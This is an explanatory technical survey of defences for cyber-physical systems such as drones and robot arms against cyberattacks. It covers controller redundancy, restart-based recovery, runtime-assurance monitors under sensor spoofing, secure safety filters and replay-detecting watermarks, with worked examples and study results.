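Engineers often protect a machine by giving it more controllers than it needs. They can do this in three ways, which work very differently against an attacker:

1. Identical copies: several computers run the same program, and a voter passes on the output that most of them agree on.
2. Different programs: each computer runs its own program for the same task, ideally written by a separate team, and a voter again compares the outputs.
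3. A simple backup for a complex controller: this is the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor decides which controller is in charge and nobody votes.

Identical copies of a controller protect against a broken computer but not against a design error. They also do little against an exploit, an input crafted to take over a program through a flaw in it. The copies must receive the same inputs for their outputs to agree, so a message that takes over one copy takes over all of them, and the voter passes their unanimous malicious command. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection to fault-tolerant designs in general, since an intelligent attacker can exploit a vulnerability that all the components share.

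### How a shared flaw undoes a vote

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each of three controllers, and success against one makes success against the others no more likely. The attacker wins the vote by compromising at least two, which has a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

Voting has cut the risk from 10% to 2.8%. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the attacker has a single exploit that works on all three. The probability of losing the vote becomes

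0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 ≈ 0.077.

Almost two thirds of this risk comes from the shared exploit, which extra controllers don't prevent. Five controllers reduce the total risk only to about 5.8%, and no number of them can bring it below 5%. If the controllers are identical, nearly every exploit works on all of them, so an attacker with a 10% chance of compromising one has about a 10% chance of compromising them all.

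Writing different programs for the same task, which engineers call N-version programming, makes one exploit less likely to work on all of them. But the programs may still use the same operating system or library, or follow the same faulty specification. If the protocol lets a drone release its parachute while climbing, three independently written autopilots may all accept the command. *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Li, Wang and Zhang, 2025) adds that running several versions at once is expensive. Working out which version to distrust is also harder after an attack than after a fault.

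Bansal and colleagues describe the Simplex architecture as "functional redundancy", in which the parts use different methods and therefore share fewer ways of failing. A backup controller that can only brake and hover doesn't need the code that reads camera images or mission files, so an exploit for that code wouldn't work on it. This advantage depends on isolating the controllers from each other, since a flaw in an operating system they shared would affect both.

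### BFT++

Software tools can also automatically create versions of a program that behave the same but differ in where their code and data sit in memory, or in how the processor's instructions are encoded. Many exploits work only if the attacker knows these details. Such an exploit usually crashes a version whose layout differs from the one it was written for.

BFT++, which Mertoguno and colleagues published in 2019, uses that crash as an alarm. The name comes from "Byzantine fault tolerance", the ability to withstand components that behave in arbitrary ways, including deliberately misleading ones. Niu, Al Maruf and colleagues (2022), in *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee*, describe a design that works roughly as follows:

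1. Several controllers run different versions of the software. One more controller, the backup, receives its inputs a few control cycles late, through a buffer.
2. An exploit arrives. It may take over one version, but it crashes another, within two control cycles at worst.
3. The crash triggers recovery. The system empties the buffer, so the exploit never reaches the backup.
4. The system restores the other controllers from the backup, which takes up to two more cycles.

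The buffer must hold more than two cycles of input, or the exploit could reach the backup before the alarm. Unlike a vote, this method needs only one controller to react badly to the exploit. The system doesn't have to identify which controllers the attacker has taken over, because it restores all of them.

BFT++ works only if the attack causes a crash. Changing the memory layout does not change what a program does with a valid message, so stealthy commands would affect every version without crashing any. An attacker who planted malicious code without causing a crash could also wait to act until the same input had passed through the buffer and corrupted the backup.

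### One model for BFT++ and Simplex

Niu and colleagues, who also include Mertoguno, describe BFT++, restart-based designs and Simplex with one mathematical model. The model is a hybrid system because it combines the machine's continuous motion with the status of its computers, which changes in jumps. The computers may be normal, corrupted, under restoration, rebooting or under the backup controller's command. The remaining status is safety violation, which the system cannot leave once it enters.

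Five timing parameters, counted in control cycles, limit how long the computers can stay in each status:

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N₁ | Longest time from intrusion to crash, with redundant controllers |
| N₂ | Longest time to restore the controllers from the backup |
| N₃ | Longest time from intrusion to crash, without redundant controllers |
| N₄ | Longest time to reboot |
| N₅ | Running time between scheduled restarts |

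For BFT++, the machine has to survive N₁ + N₂ = 4 cycles without a trustworthy controller. In the Simplex part of the model, the handover to the backup takes no time, which leaves out the reaction delay.

The condition for safety uses a reserve. Let h(x) be a measure of safety that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and let c be the reserve that the machine must hold in normal operation. Let A be the longest time, in seconds, that the machine can be without a clean controller, and τ the time a clean controller needs to rebuild the reserve. The machine never leaves the safe set if:

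1. no command that the actuators can carry out makes h fall faster than c/A per second;
2. whenever h is below c, the clean controller raises it by at least c/τ per second;
3. once h has reached c, the clean controller keeps it from falling below c again;
4. at least A + τ seconds pass between the start of one successful attack and the start of the next.

An attack can then use up the reserve but not exceed it, and the machine recovers its full reserve before the next attack. For Simplex, c is zero and only the third condition remains.

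The fourth condition is the hardest to rely on. Suppose the drone's controllers run 20 times a second, so that four cycles take 0.2 seconds, and it is flying toward its fence at 10 m/s. As in the geofence example, an attacker who accelerates the drone at 4 m/s² for that long uses up 3.7 metres of stopping distance, so the drone needs a 3.7-metre reserve. The restored controller then brakes from 10.8 m/s at 5 m/s², which takes about 2.2 seconds and stops the drone exactly at the fence. Flying 3.7 metres back at 4 m/s² takes another 1.4 seconds. The drone can therefore survive a 0.2-second attack, but it needs about 3.5 seconds before it can survive another, and an attacker with a working exploit can repeat the attack immediately.

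Niu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated Boeing 747 that had to keep its yaw rate, the speed at which its nose turns left or right, below a limit. An attacker pushed the yaw rate over the limit from the second to the fifth control cycle with BFT++, and from the second to the eleventh with a single controller that rebooted after a crash. Both results count as safe because this version of the condition allows a "budget" of time or distance outside the limit, of which the two designs used about 19% and 52% respectively. A budget is reasonable here because the limit protects passengers' comfort and their baggage. If crossing the limit would mean a collision or a crash into the ground, engineers have to set the budget to zero and hold a reserve.

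### Restarting from a clean copy

Al Maruf and colleagues consider Simplex and S3A, which adds a timing check to Simplex, unsuitable for systems under cyberattack. This is too strong where isolation stops the attacker from reaching the monitor and the backup, because the backup can still keep the machine safe. But neither design removes the malicious code from the main processor, so after the switch the drone can only hover, land, or return control to the same malware.

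Restart-based designs remove malicious code by reloading the software from a clean copy, either on a schedule or when something goes wrong. Researchers often call the scheduled version software rejuvenation, which *Software Rejuvenation for Safe Operation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Romagnoli, Krogh and colleagues) defines as periodically restoring a system's software and data from a saved image. Such designs work because machines have inertia, which keeps a drone, for example, flying for a moment without any computation. A server that restarts every few seconds loses its users' requests.

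Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, worked out how often the restarts have to come. Their design repeats four steps:

1. A small external timer resets the processor, which loads its software from read-only memory.
2. The processor keeps its network and debugging connections closed. A backup controller steadies the machine while another program calculates when the next restart must happen.
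3. The processor sends that time to the timer, which accepts only one setting per cycle. Malware that arrives later cannot postpone the restart.
4. The processor opens its connections and starts the primary controller, which runs until the timer expires.

The calculation assumes that an attacker takes over the moment the connections open and can send any command until the next restart. If that restart is δ seconds away and a reboot takes Tᵣ seconds, the machine must stay in the safe set for δ + Tᵣ seconds, whatever commands it receives. The backup must also be able to bring the machine safely into the recoverable set from wherever the attacker leaves it. If no value of δ meets these requirements, the connections stay closed and the backup keeps control until the machine is farther from danger.

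Restarting the controller follows the monitor's switching rule, but with a much longer reaction delay. If the controller runs for one second and takes 0.39 seconds to reboot, the delay is 1.39 seconds. A drone flying toward its fence at 10 m/s then needs 42 metres of room before the fence, compared with 13.7 metres when a monitor checks its motion continuously.

Abdi and colleagues tried the design on two systems. One was a laboratory helicopter, a bench-mounted model that has two rotors and can move about three axes. It could safely run for at most 1.23 seconds before a restart, and the reboot took 0.39 seconds. The other was a simulated warehouse whose temperature had to stay between 20 and 30 °C. The temperature changes so slowly that an attacker could have full control for up to 6,235 seconds, or about an hour and three quarters, so an assumed reboot time of 10 seconds hardly mattered.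 The primary controller was available 99.9% of the time in the warehouse but only 64.3% of the time on the helicopter.

The researchers then ran malicious code on the controllers. In the harshest test, the code switched off the helicopter's rotors as soon as the connections opened. The helicopter never hit the surface below it, but it made no progress on its task because it spent most of its time rebooting or under the backup's control. In the warehouse, the code turned on all the heaters while it was 45 °C outside, and the system restarted before the room reached 30 °C. These tests support the safety claim well, but they began after the break-in and did not measure how hard breaking in would be.

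*Securing Real-Time Internet-of-Things* (2017) describes the same design for a drone. The attacker steers the drone toward the unsafe zone, but the timer expires before the drone gets there. *Runtime System Support for CPS Software Rejuvenation* (2023) reports an implementation of periodic restoring for the PX4 autopilot.

### You Only Live Once

*YOLO* ("You Only Live Once"; Arroyo, Ibn Ziad and colleagues, 2019) uses no backup controller. It resets the ordinary controller as often as the machine can tolerate and changes the software's layout each time. The attacker loses access at every reset and, ideally, has to develop a new exploit. The researchers reset a car's engine controller every 125 milliseconds and a quadcopter's flight controller every second without violating either machine's safety requirements.

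Resetting a flight controller also erases its data about the flight. It can recover most of this, such as the drone's position and speed, from its sensors. Other data has to survive the reset. *FIRED* (2017), an earlier paper on the method, gives the example of a quadcopter's sensor calibration, which the drone can't repeat in the air. An attacker could use such data to carry malicious changes through a reset, so the paper suggests encrypting the data or moving it at every reset.

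Frequent resets help most against slow exploits. Arroyo and colleagues cite an attack that got past a randomised memory layout by repeated guessing, which took at least 29 seconds on a 1.8 GHz computer. They estimate that it would take over four minutes on a typical 200 MHz microcontroller, far longer than the quadcopter's one second between resets. This estimate is a rough scaling by processor speed. They also acknowledge that some flaws give an attacker control instantly. They assume that the attacker is near the vehicle only briefly and wants to take control of it, so their design does not cover someone who only wants to stop it from working.

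YOLO needs almost no new hardware, and software can trigger the resets. An external clock is much safer against malware, however, because code that has taken over the controller could cancel a software-triggered reset.

Al Maruf and colleagues compared several designs in a simulation of a car that must not get too close to the car ahead. The controllers ran ten times a second, and the attacker struck as often as each design's assumptions allowed:

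| Design | Time some controller was running | Time a clean controller was running | Largest loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFT++ | 75% | 50% | 0.109 |
| Reset on a timer (YOLO) | 50% | 0% | 0.115 |
| Reset on a timer, then a backup (Abdi) | 80% | 20% | 0.132 |
| Reset after a crash | 83% | 33% | 0.090 |

All four designs kept the cars far enough apart. The second column matters more than the first because the first includes the time when the attacker was in control. Under constant attack, YOLO's controller was compromised whenever it ran, and the car stayed safe only because it slowed down by itself during each reset. The ranking is less informative than it looks because the simulation assumed the Abdi design restarts in a single cycle, or 0.1 seconds, about a quarter of the time that Abdi and colleagues measured. The two crash-triggered designs would also do much worse against an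 exploit that causes no crash.

### The flaw survives the restart

A restart removes malicious code but not the flaw that let it in, so Abdi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may be able to repeat the same attack. To make this harder, their prototype randomises the order in which it creates and runs its tasks. Li and colleagues object that an exploit can still crash the program even if randomisation stops it from taking control. An attacker who keeps sending the exploit may no longer be able to steer the drone, but can still keep its primary controller from working.

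Restarting every 20 seconds prevents an attack that needs 30 seconds of preparation, but restarts can also increase the risk. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of success in the first 20 seconds after each start, and almost none for the next few minutes. Without restarts, the risk over 200 seconds stays near 5%. With a restart every 20 seconds, the attacker gets ten chances, and the risk rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Abdi and colleagues show the same effect with probability curves. The effect applies to restarts on a fixed schedule. It doesn't make their main design unsafe, because that design keeps the machine safe even if every attack succeeds immediately.

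Restarts also depend on the stored software being clean. Abdi and colleagues assume that it contains no malicious code and that nobody can change it while the machine is running. If an attacker hid malicious instructions in the software before the manufacturer stored it, each restart reloads them, and attestation does not reveal them. In the Abdi design, such an attacker controls the machine even while the connections are closed, because the backup controller and the calculation of the next restart come from the same stored copy. A separate monitor still works against this attack.

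Read-only storage also makes it harder to install corrected software, which is the lasting remedy for a flaw. The manufacturer again has to choose between requiring a service visit and allowing remote access to the trusted base.

### Vehicles that cannot wait for a reboot

Some machines cannot go without control for as long as a restart takes. Li and colleagues found that the Jackal, a small wheeled robot, strayed more than 0.4 metres from its path if recovery took longer than about 0.2 seconds. Restarting its control program took 3.56 seconds, and rebooting the whole computer took 87.3 seconds. The laboratory helicopter rebooted in 0.39 seconds because it ran a very small operating system and its developers had shortened the start-up. A ground robot may be able to stop and wait for the restart if its motors stop when commands stop, but a drone in the air cannot.

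Two identical controllers can take turns, with one flying the drone while the other restarts. This keeps the drone under control during a long reboot, but the same exploit works on both controllers. A better solution is to have an isolated backup fly the drone while the main computer restarts, so that the length of the reboot affects availability but not safety. If the main computer took as long to restart as the Jackal's, the drone would hover for about a minute and a half and, by the START study's figures, use about a tenth of a consumer drone's battery life. Abdi's group had used separate hardware for this purpose in an earlier design, and developed the 2017 version partly to avoid needing it.

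Li and colleagues propose a faster recovery that also deals with the surviving flaw. Their system, Gecko, divides the control program into compartments and saves a clean snapshot of its data after start-up. When a detector reports an attack, Gecko:

1. finds the compartment that let the malicious input in;
2. replaces it with a simpler fail-safe version, so that the same exploit no longer works;
3. restores the program's data from the snapshot.

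If the flaw were in the code that handles messages from the ground, for example, the drone could carry on as if it had lost contact. Gecko also stops the program from changing the settings of its sensors and actuators after start-up, so they don't need setting up again. Setup can take several seconds, and it made over 83% of tasks miss their deadlines when the researchers restored a snapshot without this protection.

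The researchers tested Gecko on a real robot arm and on simulated versions of the Jackal and an ArduPilot drone. It slowed normal operation by about 8%. During recovery, the control tasks met 83.3% of their deadlines, which is a large improvement on a restart. However, Gecko is meant for systems that can tolerate an occasional late result, and the safety proof for runtime assurance requires that the backup never be late.

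Gecko also needs a detector that recognises the attack. The prototype's detector checks for two signs of memory corruption: a program running its instructions in a forbidden order, and data taking a forbidden value. It would miss a harmful command that the program processes correctly. Gecko also depends on a trustworthy operating system, so it doesn't protect against an attacker with administrator rights. On a drone, Gecko would therefore work best inside the primary controller, where it could restore full service quickly after many attacks. An isolated monitor and backup would keep the drone safe when Gecko fails.

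## Can false sensor data blind the monitor?

Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, got past a protection system by feeding it old sensor readings. The worm is best known for changing the speed of the plant's centrifuges, but its earlier attack was about ten times as complex (Schneier, 2013, *More on Stuxnet*). The earlier attack targeted the controllers that protected the plant's cascades, its groups of connected centrifuges. Nobody would have discovered it without the later one, according to The Langner Group's *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013), which also describes the attack's target and summarises three years of research on the worm.

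The malicious code sat between the controller's electrical inputs and its legitimate program. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop once the attack began. The legitimate program kept running, but on the recorded readings. The operators' screens and any alarm software also showed normal values.

The damage Stuxnet did is hard to estimate. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant* reports a major problem in one part of the plant between November 2009 and late January 2010, which directly affected at least 11 cascades. But up to 10% of centrifuges of this type broke each year without any sabotage, according to officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

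Stuxnet corrupted the controller itself, which good isolation should prevent. An attacker can achieve the same effect from outside by making a sensor misread the world while all the software is intact. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) mentions sound waves that alter the readings of motion sensors, and the suspected use of false GPS signals against the RQ-170, a US drone that Iran captured. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) cites an attack on a car's speed measurements that could mislead the anti-lock brakes and make the driver lose control.

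The safety proof for runtime assurance assumes the switching rule uses the machine's true state, but a monitor has only measurements. In the geofence example, the monitor hands over control when the measured distance to the fence falls to 13.7 metres. If an attacker adds 12 metres to that measurement, the drone is 1.7 metres from the fence when the monitor hands over.

### How many false sensors can a monitor withstand?

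Suppose the drone has three sensors that each measure its distance to the fence, and an attacker controls at most one of them. If they read 20, 8 and 8 metres, the fence must be 8 metres away, because otherwise at least two sensors would be wrong. If the drone had only two sensors and they read 20 and 8 metres, either could be wrong.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a preprint about mobile phone networks, extends this reasoning to systems with many different measurements. The primary controller is a learned program that distributes traffic among radio cells, and the safety rule is that no cell may be overloaded. The monitor relies partly on reports from phones, and an attacker can easily own a phone. Al-Eryani calls each stream of measurements a channel.

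The main theorem assumes that there is no measurement noise and no reaction delay. It concerns monitors that leave the primary controller in charge as long as the system is inside a permitted region. Such a monitor can guarantee safety against an attacker who controls any q channels if and only if the following condition holds:

*After the removal of any 2q channels, the remaining ones still determine the safety-relevant quantity.*

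When the channels have to determine the whole state, control theorists call this condition 2q-sparse observability.

To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose two different states each fit the data with at most q false channels. At most 2q channels would be false in one state or the other, and the rest agree with both. If those remaining channels determine the safety-relevant quantity, it must be the same in both states. The monitor can then work out whether to intervene, even if it cannot tell which channels are false.

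If the condition fails, some safe trajectory and some unsafe one give the same readings on all but 2q channels. The attacker takes over q of those 2q channels and makes them report the safe trajectory while the system follows the unsafe one. The other q report correctly. The monitor's data are then consistent both with an unsafe system in which the attacker controls the first q channels and with a safe system in which the attacker controls the other q.

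For the drone with two sensors, the two explanations are:

| | Sensor A | Sensor B | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls A | 20 m (false) | 8 m | 8 m |
| Attacker controls B | 20 m | 8 m (false) | 20 m |

The readings are identical in both rows, so a monitor that leaves the drone alone at 20 metres must also leave it alone at 8. A better algorithm or a faster computer would not help, because nothing in the data distinguishes the two cases. More precise sensors would not help either. This is also why the condition involves 2q channels when the attacker controls only q. The attacker doesn't need to falsify the other q channels, because the monitor must allow that those channels could be the false ones.

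The impossibility half of the theorem also requires that the primary controller can steer the system along the hidden unsafe trajectory. In a simulated ring network of six cells, the controller could do this with three or more actuators, but not with one or two. A drone that can fly toward its fence meets this requirement.

The attacker may also need an accurate model of the system to keep the false channels consistent with the others. When Al-Eryani gave the simulated attacker a model with an error of 1%, the attack became detectable in 92% of trials. With an error of 0.5%, it became detectable in 76%. The need for an accurate model gives some protection to a complicated network, but little to the drone. An attacker who adds a constant 12 metres to one position sensor needs no model, because the false position still moves exactly as the drone does.

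The type of sensors can matter more than their number. Tan and colleagues describe a vehicle with eight sensors, two for position and two for speed along each of two axes. This vehicle fails the condition even for one false sensor. Without the two sensors for east–west position, the speed readings show how far the vehicle has moved in that direction but not where it started. Six position sensors, three for each axis, would be enough, because successive positions also reveal the speed.

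Sensors of the same kind can fail together. Three satellite receivers on one drone would probably all pick up the same counterfeit signal, so they give little more protection than one. The theorem does not determine q, so designers have to choose it by judging which sensors an attacker could reach at the same time. A guarantee that covers one false sensor does not hold if the attacker controls three.

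### Getting by with less

The monitor needs accurate data only about the quantities its safety limits depend on. If a drone's only fence is to the north, an attacker can falsify its east–west position without affecting safety. In the eight-sensor vehicle, one false sensor can hide the true position but not the true speed, because the position sensors and the speed sensors both provide information about speed. Tan and colleagues therefore show that the vehicle can guarantee it will obey a speed limit, but not a fence, when any single sensor is false.

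Al-Eryani calculated that the monitor in the six-cell network can withstand one false channel if the rule protects every cell, two if it protects only one important cell, and three if it limits only the total traffic. A rule about three cells brought no improvement. In a comparison of 32 networks, limiting only total traffic raised the number of tolerable false channels in 78% of them, but never in networks arranged as a chain. These gains come from guaranteeing less, because a network can keep its total traffic within the limit while one of its cells is badly overloaded.

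Trusted channels can help much more. Some of the network's measurements come from counters inside the base stations, which an attacker who only has phones cannot falsify. With three such counters and six phone-based channels, the ordinary condition allows two false channels. But if the attacker can reach only the phone-based channels, the monitor can tolerate all six being false, because the three counters are enough to determine the state of the network. With only two counters, the monitor still needs the phones and can tolerate just one false channel.

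Likewise, the drone would need only one position sensor for safety if an attacker could not influence that sensor. Such a sensor is hard to find for a vehicle in the open, where anyone can transmit radio signals or shine a light at it. Finding one is easier for a factory robot, because its joint sensors are inside the machine.

The placement of trusted sensors also matters, sometimes in counterintuitive ways. In the six-cell ring, the monitor can withstand two false channels if two counters are in neighbouring cells, but only one if they are on opposite sides. Al-Eryani warns against generalising from this result, because another network could give the opposite one. Engineers have to calculate the best positions for each system.

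The calculated number of false channels that the monitor can tolerate can be too high when the model of the network comes from measured data. In one such model, an error of about 0.14% raised the number from one to three. Certain changes are completely invisible to some groups of channels in the true system, but the estimated model made them seem faintly visible, at a level that real noise would hide. Engineers should therefore count a change as visible only if it stands out by a stated minimum amount.

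These figures come from one unreviewed preprint by a single researcher, and most of them describe one small simulated network. The code was not yet public when the preprint appeared. The theorem is better supported than the figures, because half of it follows from an established result on recovering a system's state from partly false measurements, and the other half has a short proof.

### Acting on every plausible state

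A monitor can stay safe even when the condition fails, if it intervenes even when the machine may be in no danger. It works out every state that fits the data and hands control to the backup if any of those states requires it. With readings of 20 and 8 metres, it treats the fence as 8 metres away and stops the drone. If the sensors have disagreed by 12 metres all along, it intervenes as soon as the lower reading reaches 13.7 metres, so the drone can stop in time whichever sensor is right.

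Averaging the readings would be dangerous. The average of 20 metres and 8 metres is 14 metres, which is above the threshold, so the drone would fly on. If the true distance is 8 metres, the drone can no longer stop before the fence, since it needs at least 10 metres to brake from 10 m/s.

Al-Eryani compared five monitors in a simulation of the same attack. The network was safe as long as no cell's load was more than 1 unit from its target:

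| Monitor | Backup took over | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one plausible state, which the attacker can choose | Never | 52.9 |
| Finds the best overall fit to all channels | Step 14 | 0.770 |
| Intervenes whenever the data fits conflicting states | Step 5 | 0.228 |
| Considers all plausible states | Step 13 | 0.580 |
| Considers all plausible states, but uses outdated ones | Step 18 | 18.5 |

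The monitor that accounted for all plausible states let the primary controller run until step 13, while the one that reacted to any conflict stopped it at step 5. The best-fit monitor also kept the network safe against this attack, but it doesn't guarantee safety. It compromises between readings, and the drone example shows how that can fail.

The monitor works out the plausible states from readings taken at several recent moments, and the result describes the system at the first of those moments. The monitor must then calculate how each state has developed since. This calculation is easy to leave out, and the last row shows the result: the monitor intervened two steps after the network had become unsafe.

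The monitor that considers all plausible states is consistent with the impossibility result, because it sometimes intervenes when the true state is well inside the permitted region. This keeps the system safe but reduces its availability. The reduction can be large, since an attacker who controls one of two position sensors can also trigger the fallback deliberately.

Real sensors are noisy, which enlarges the set of plausible states. Suppose each of the drone's three position sensors is accurate to within 1 metre unless the attacker has falsified it. A position is plausible only if it lies within 1 metre of at least two readings. Any two plausible positions must therefore lie within 1 metre of the same reading, so they can be no more than 2 metres apart. The monitor may intervene up to 2 metres early, but no earlier, even if one sensor is false.

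The general formula is

D = 2v/γ,

where D is the largest difference between plausible states in the safety-relevant quantity, v is the limit on the noise, and γ measures how clearly that quantity shows up in the channels that are left after removing the worst 2q. In the example with three sensors, v is 1 metre and γ is 1. With two sensors, nothing is left after removing both, so γ is zero and D has no limit. The primary controller can work without needless interruptions only if the permitted region ends at least D before the point where the monitor intervenes.

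Switching to the backup may not keep the system safe if the backup relies on the same false sensors. A drone that hovers by holding its satellite position will move if the false position moves, because it tries to correct a drift that isn't real. This could take the drone across the fence even after the monitor has switched to the backup. The backup therefore has to use sensors that the attacker cannot affect, or commands that are safe in every plausible state.

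### Secure safety filters

A secure safety filter looks for such commands. The version that Tan and colleagues presented in 2024 makes no prior assumption about which sensors are trustworthy, only about how many can be false. In each control cycle, it does the following:

1. It takes the recent readings and commands.
2. It considers every group of sensors that would remain if the maximum number were false, and looks for a state that explains all the readings in that group.
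3. It discards groups whose readings contradict each other.
4. It calculates where each remaining state would have led by now.
5. Of the commands that satisfy the safety rule for all of these states, it chooses the one closest to what the primary controller asked for.

In a simulation, an attacker controlled three of the vehicle's eight sensors and made them report a false trajectory that obeyed the vehicle's normal laws of motion. The filter found four plausible states but could not distinguish the true one from the others. It still kept the vehicle inside its permitted square by choosing commands that were safe for all four states.

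The number of groups to check grows quickly, from 56 for eight sensors with three false ones to 15,504 for twenty sensors with five false ones. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not scale to large systems. Al-Eryani's preprint describes a faster way to check the 2q condition, which took about three minutes for a network of 500 cells. The faster check does not remove this limit, because engineers can do it once at design time, while the filter has to find the plausible states in every control cycle.

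There may also be no command that is safe in every plausible state. If an aircraft could be near either its eastern or its western fence, turning away from one means turning toward the other, although a multirotor drone can often stop instead. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) show in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* that a safe command always exists if the state can still be determined exactly after removing twice as many sensors as the attacker controls. If it can be determined after removing as many sensors as the attacker controls, but not twice as many, safety is guaranteed only while the filter can find such a command.

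A simulation tested this weaker case with a vehicle that had five sensors, which measured its two position coordinates, its heading, and its distance and direction from a fixed point. Any three of the sensors were enough to work out the vehicle's state while it was moving, except when it drove exactly along one of the axes. A remote computer steered the vehicle but received only the two position coordinates, both of which the attacker had falsified. The false data showed the vehicle following its planned curve while it was leaving its permitted lane. With the filter on board, which could read all five sensors, the vehicle stayed in the lane, and the filter changed the commands only near the lane's edge.

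Tan's group also tested a secure safety filter on a real quadcopter, together with researchers from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The drone had to stay inside a square of 6 by 6 metres while it flew a route whose corners were only 20 centimetres from the boundary. The filter received two copies of the drone's position and speed along both axes, so it had eight values in all. During each flight, an attack program altered one copy of a position value:

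| Attack | What the program did |
|---|---|
| Constant | Reported 2.5 m at all times |
| Noise | Added random errors, typically about 0.75 m |
| Scale | Reported a quarter of the true value |
| Shift | Added 1.5 m |

The drone first flew with an ordinary safety filter, which does not account for false data. It left the square under the constant, scale and shift attacks. After the researchers switched on the secure filter, it returned to the square and resumed its route, although under the shift attack it kept further from one side than necessary. An earlier simulation gave similar results, except that a smaller shift of half a metre did not push the drone out.

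These flights show that the filter can run on a real drone and work despite the drone's complicated dynamics. They are weaker evidence that it would withstand a real sensor attack. Although the drone carried two flight controllers with their own sensors, the second set of values was an exact software copy of the first. Two real sets of sensors would disagree slightly even without an attack, and the filter would have to allow for this. In addition, the attack program ran on the mission computer, so the autopilot that stabilised the drone still had true measurements, whereas counterfeit satellite signals would have reached the autopilot too.

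Tan and colleagues conclude that the filter works when one of two sensor units is under attack, but their analysis covers only one false value out of eight, and an attacker who controlled a whole unit could falsify four. Engineers could instead treat each unit as a single sensor, which would leave two plausible states, one for each unit. When the filter found no safe command, the researchers made the drone stop. Stopping is a sensible fallback inside a fence, but the proof doesn't cover it, and it depends on the autopilot having an accurate measure of the drone's speed.

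Al-Eryani writes that, as far as he knows, nobody had studied deliberate corruption of a monitor's own inputs in runtime assurance. This claim is too strong, because safety filters are a form of runtime assurance and the 2024 paper by Tan and colleagues already contains essentially the same condition as his. The paper proves that a filter can keep a system safe if the parts of the system's state that remain hidden after removing twice as many sensors as are false have no effect on the safety rule. Its filter also already considered every plausible state.

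The claim holds in a narrower sense. Al-Eryani answers whether a switching monitor can detect when to switch, which he distinguishes from whether a safe command exists. He also proves that the condition is necessary for such a monitor and works out what trusted channels add. The theorem is more credible because it overlaps with the 2024 paper, which appeared at an established control conference.

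### Replayed images and watermarks

Comparing sensors doesn't help much if the machine depends on a single camera. An attacker can record the camera's images during normal operation and replay them later, much as Stuxnet did with sensor readings. The replayed images look normal because the camera really took them.

Watermarking can expose such a replay. A trusted component adds a small, secret random change to each command and checks whether the sensors show its effect. A drone might move a few centimetres left or right at random, and a live position sensor would show each movement a moment later. A recording from an earlier flight would show different movements.

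*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) combined watermarking with a Simplex switch in a simulated robot arm. A neural network with a depth-sensing camera guided the robot as it reached for a target and avoided a person's moving arm. Checking a watermark is difficult with images because no simple equation describes how a command changes thousands of pixels. The researchers therefore trained one network to compress each image to 64 numbers and another to predict how those numbers would change after each command.

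The detector adds up the differences between the predicted and received images over time and converts them into a probability that someone is replaying old images. If this probability stays above 90% for long enough, a backup controller slows the robot to a stop. The backup ignores the camera and uses sensors in the robot itself, which the study assumes the attacker can't falsify. Another learned program adjusts the size of the watermark, since larger random movements are easier to detect but make the robot less precise.

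The researchers ran 30 attacks with and without the Simplex switch:

| | Without Simplex | With Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Robot came within 3 cm of the person's arm | 20 of 30 runs | 0 of 30 runs |
| Minimum clearance | 2.3 cm | 12.2 cm |
| Mean speed at the end | 0.140 m/s | 0.003 m/s |

In two of the 30 runs with Simplex, the switch happened before the attack started. These stops were false alarms, so the switch responded to the attack in 28 runs.

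A separate test measured only detection. The detector caught 29 of 30 replays with the watermark and none without it. In the remaining run with the watermark, it had raised a false alarm before the replay began. The detector also raised a false alarm in six of 30 runs without any attack, which would be far too many for a robot in regular use.

The detector took a median of 1.23 seconds to recognise a replay. This was fast enough for a slow robot arm, but detection time adds to the reaction delay. If the drone from the geofence example needed 1.23 seconds to notice an attack on top of its usual 0.2 seconds, it would have to hand over control about 43 metres from the fence. Even this would not give a guarantee, because half of the detections took longer than 1.23 seconds. Parameshwaran and colleagues say that their results do not amount to a formal safety guarantee. They have not yet tried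 the method on a physical robot or examined what happens if the person keeps moving after the robot has stopped.

Watermarking also works only if the attacker cannot observe the random changes. Code that sits between the controller and its inputs and outputs, as Stuxnet's did, could read each outgoing command and might be able to imitate the response. The trusted component therefore has to generate and check the watermark behind the same isolation that protects the monitor.

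A more basic weakness is that a watermark detects old data, but an attacker can also falsify live data. If an attacker adds 12 metres to a live position reading, the reading still reflects every random movement of the drone, and the watermark check passes. The attack in the impossibility proof also adds a false amount to live measurements. Watermarking is therefore useful against replays, but it does not replace having enough independent sensors.

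### Why a signed measurement can still be false

Engineers can also make sensors sign and timestamp their readings, as ground stations do with commands. In the robot-arm study, this would have stopped an attacker who replaced the camera's images in transit.

But a correctly signed reading can still be false. A satellite receiver that picks up a counterfeit signal calculates a false position and signs it. A motion sensor disturbed by sound signs a false acceleration, and a camera signs an image of whatever someone holds in front of it. None of these attacks requires the signing key or access to the drone's software. Signing can reduce the number of sensors an attacker can falsify, but it doesn't make a sensor a trusted channel in the theorem's sense.

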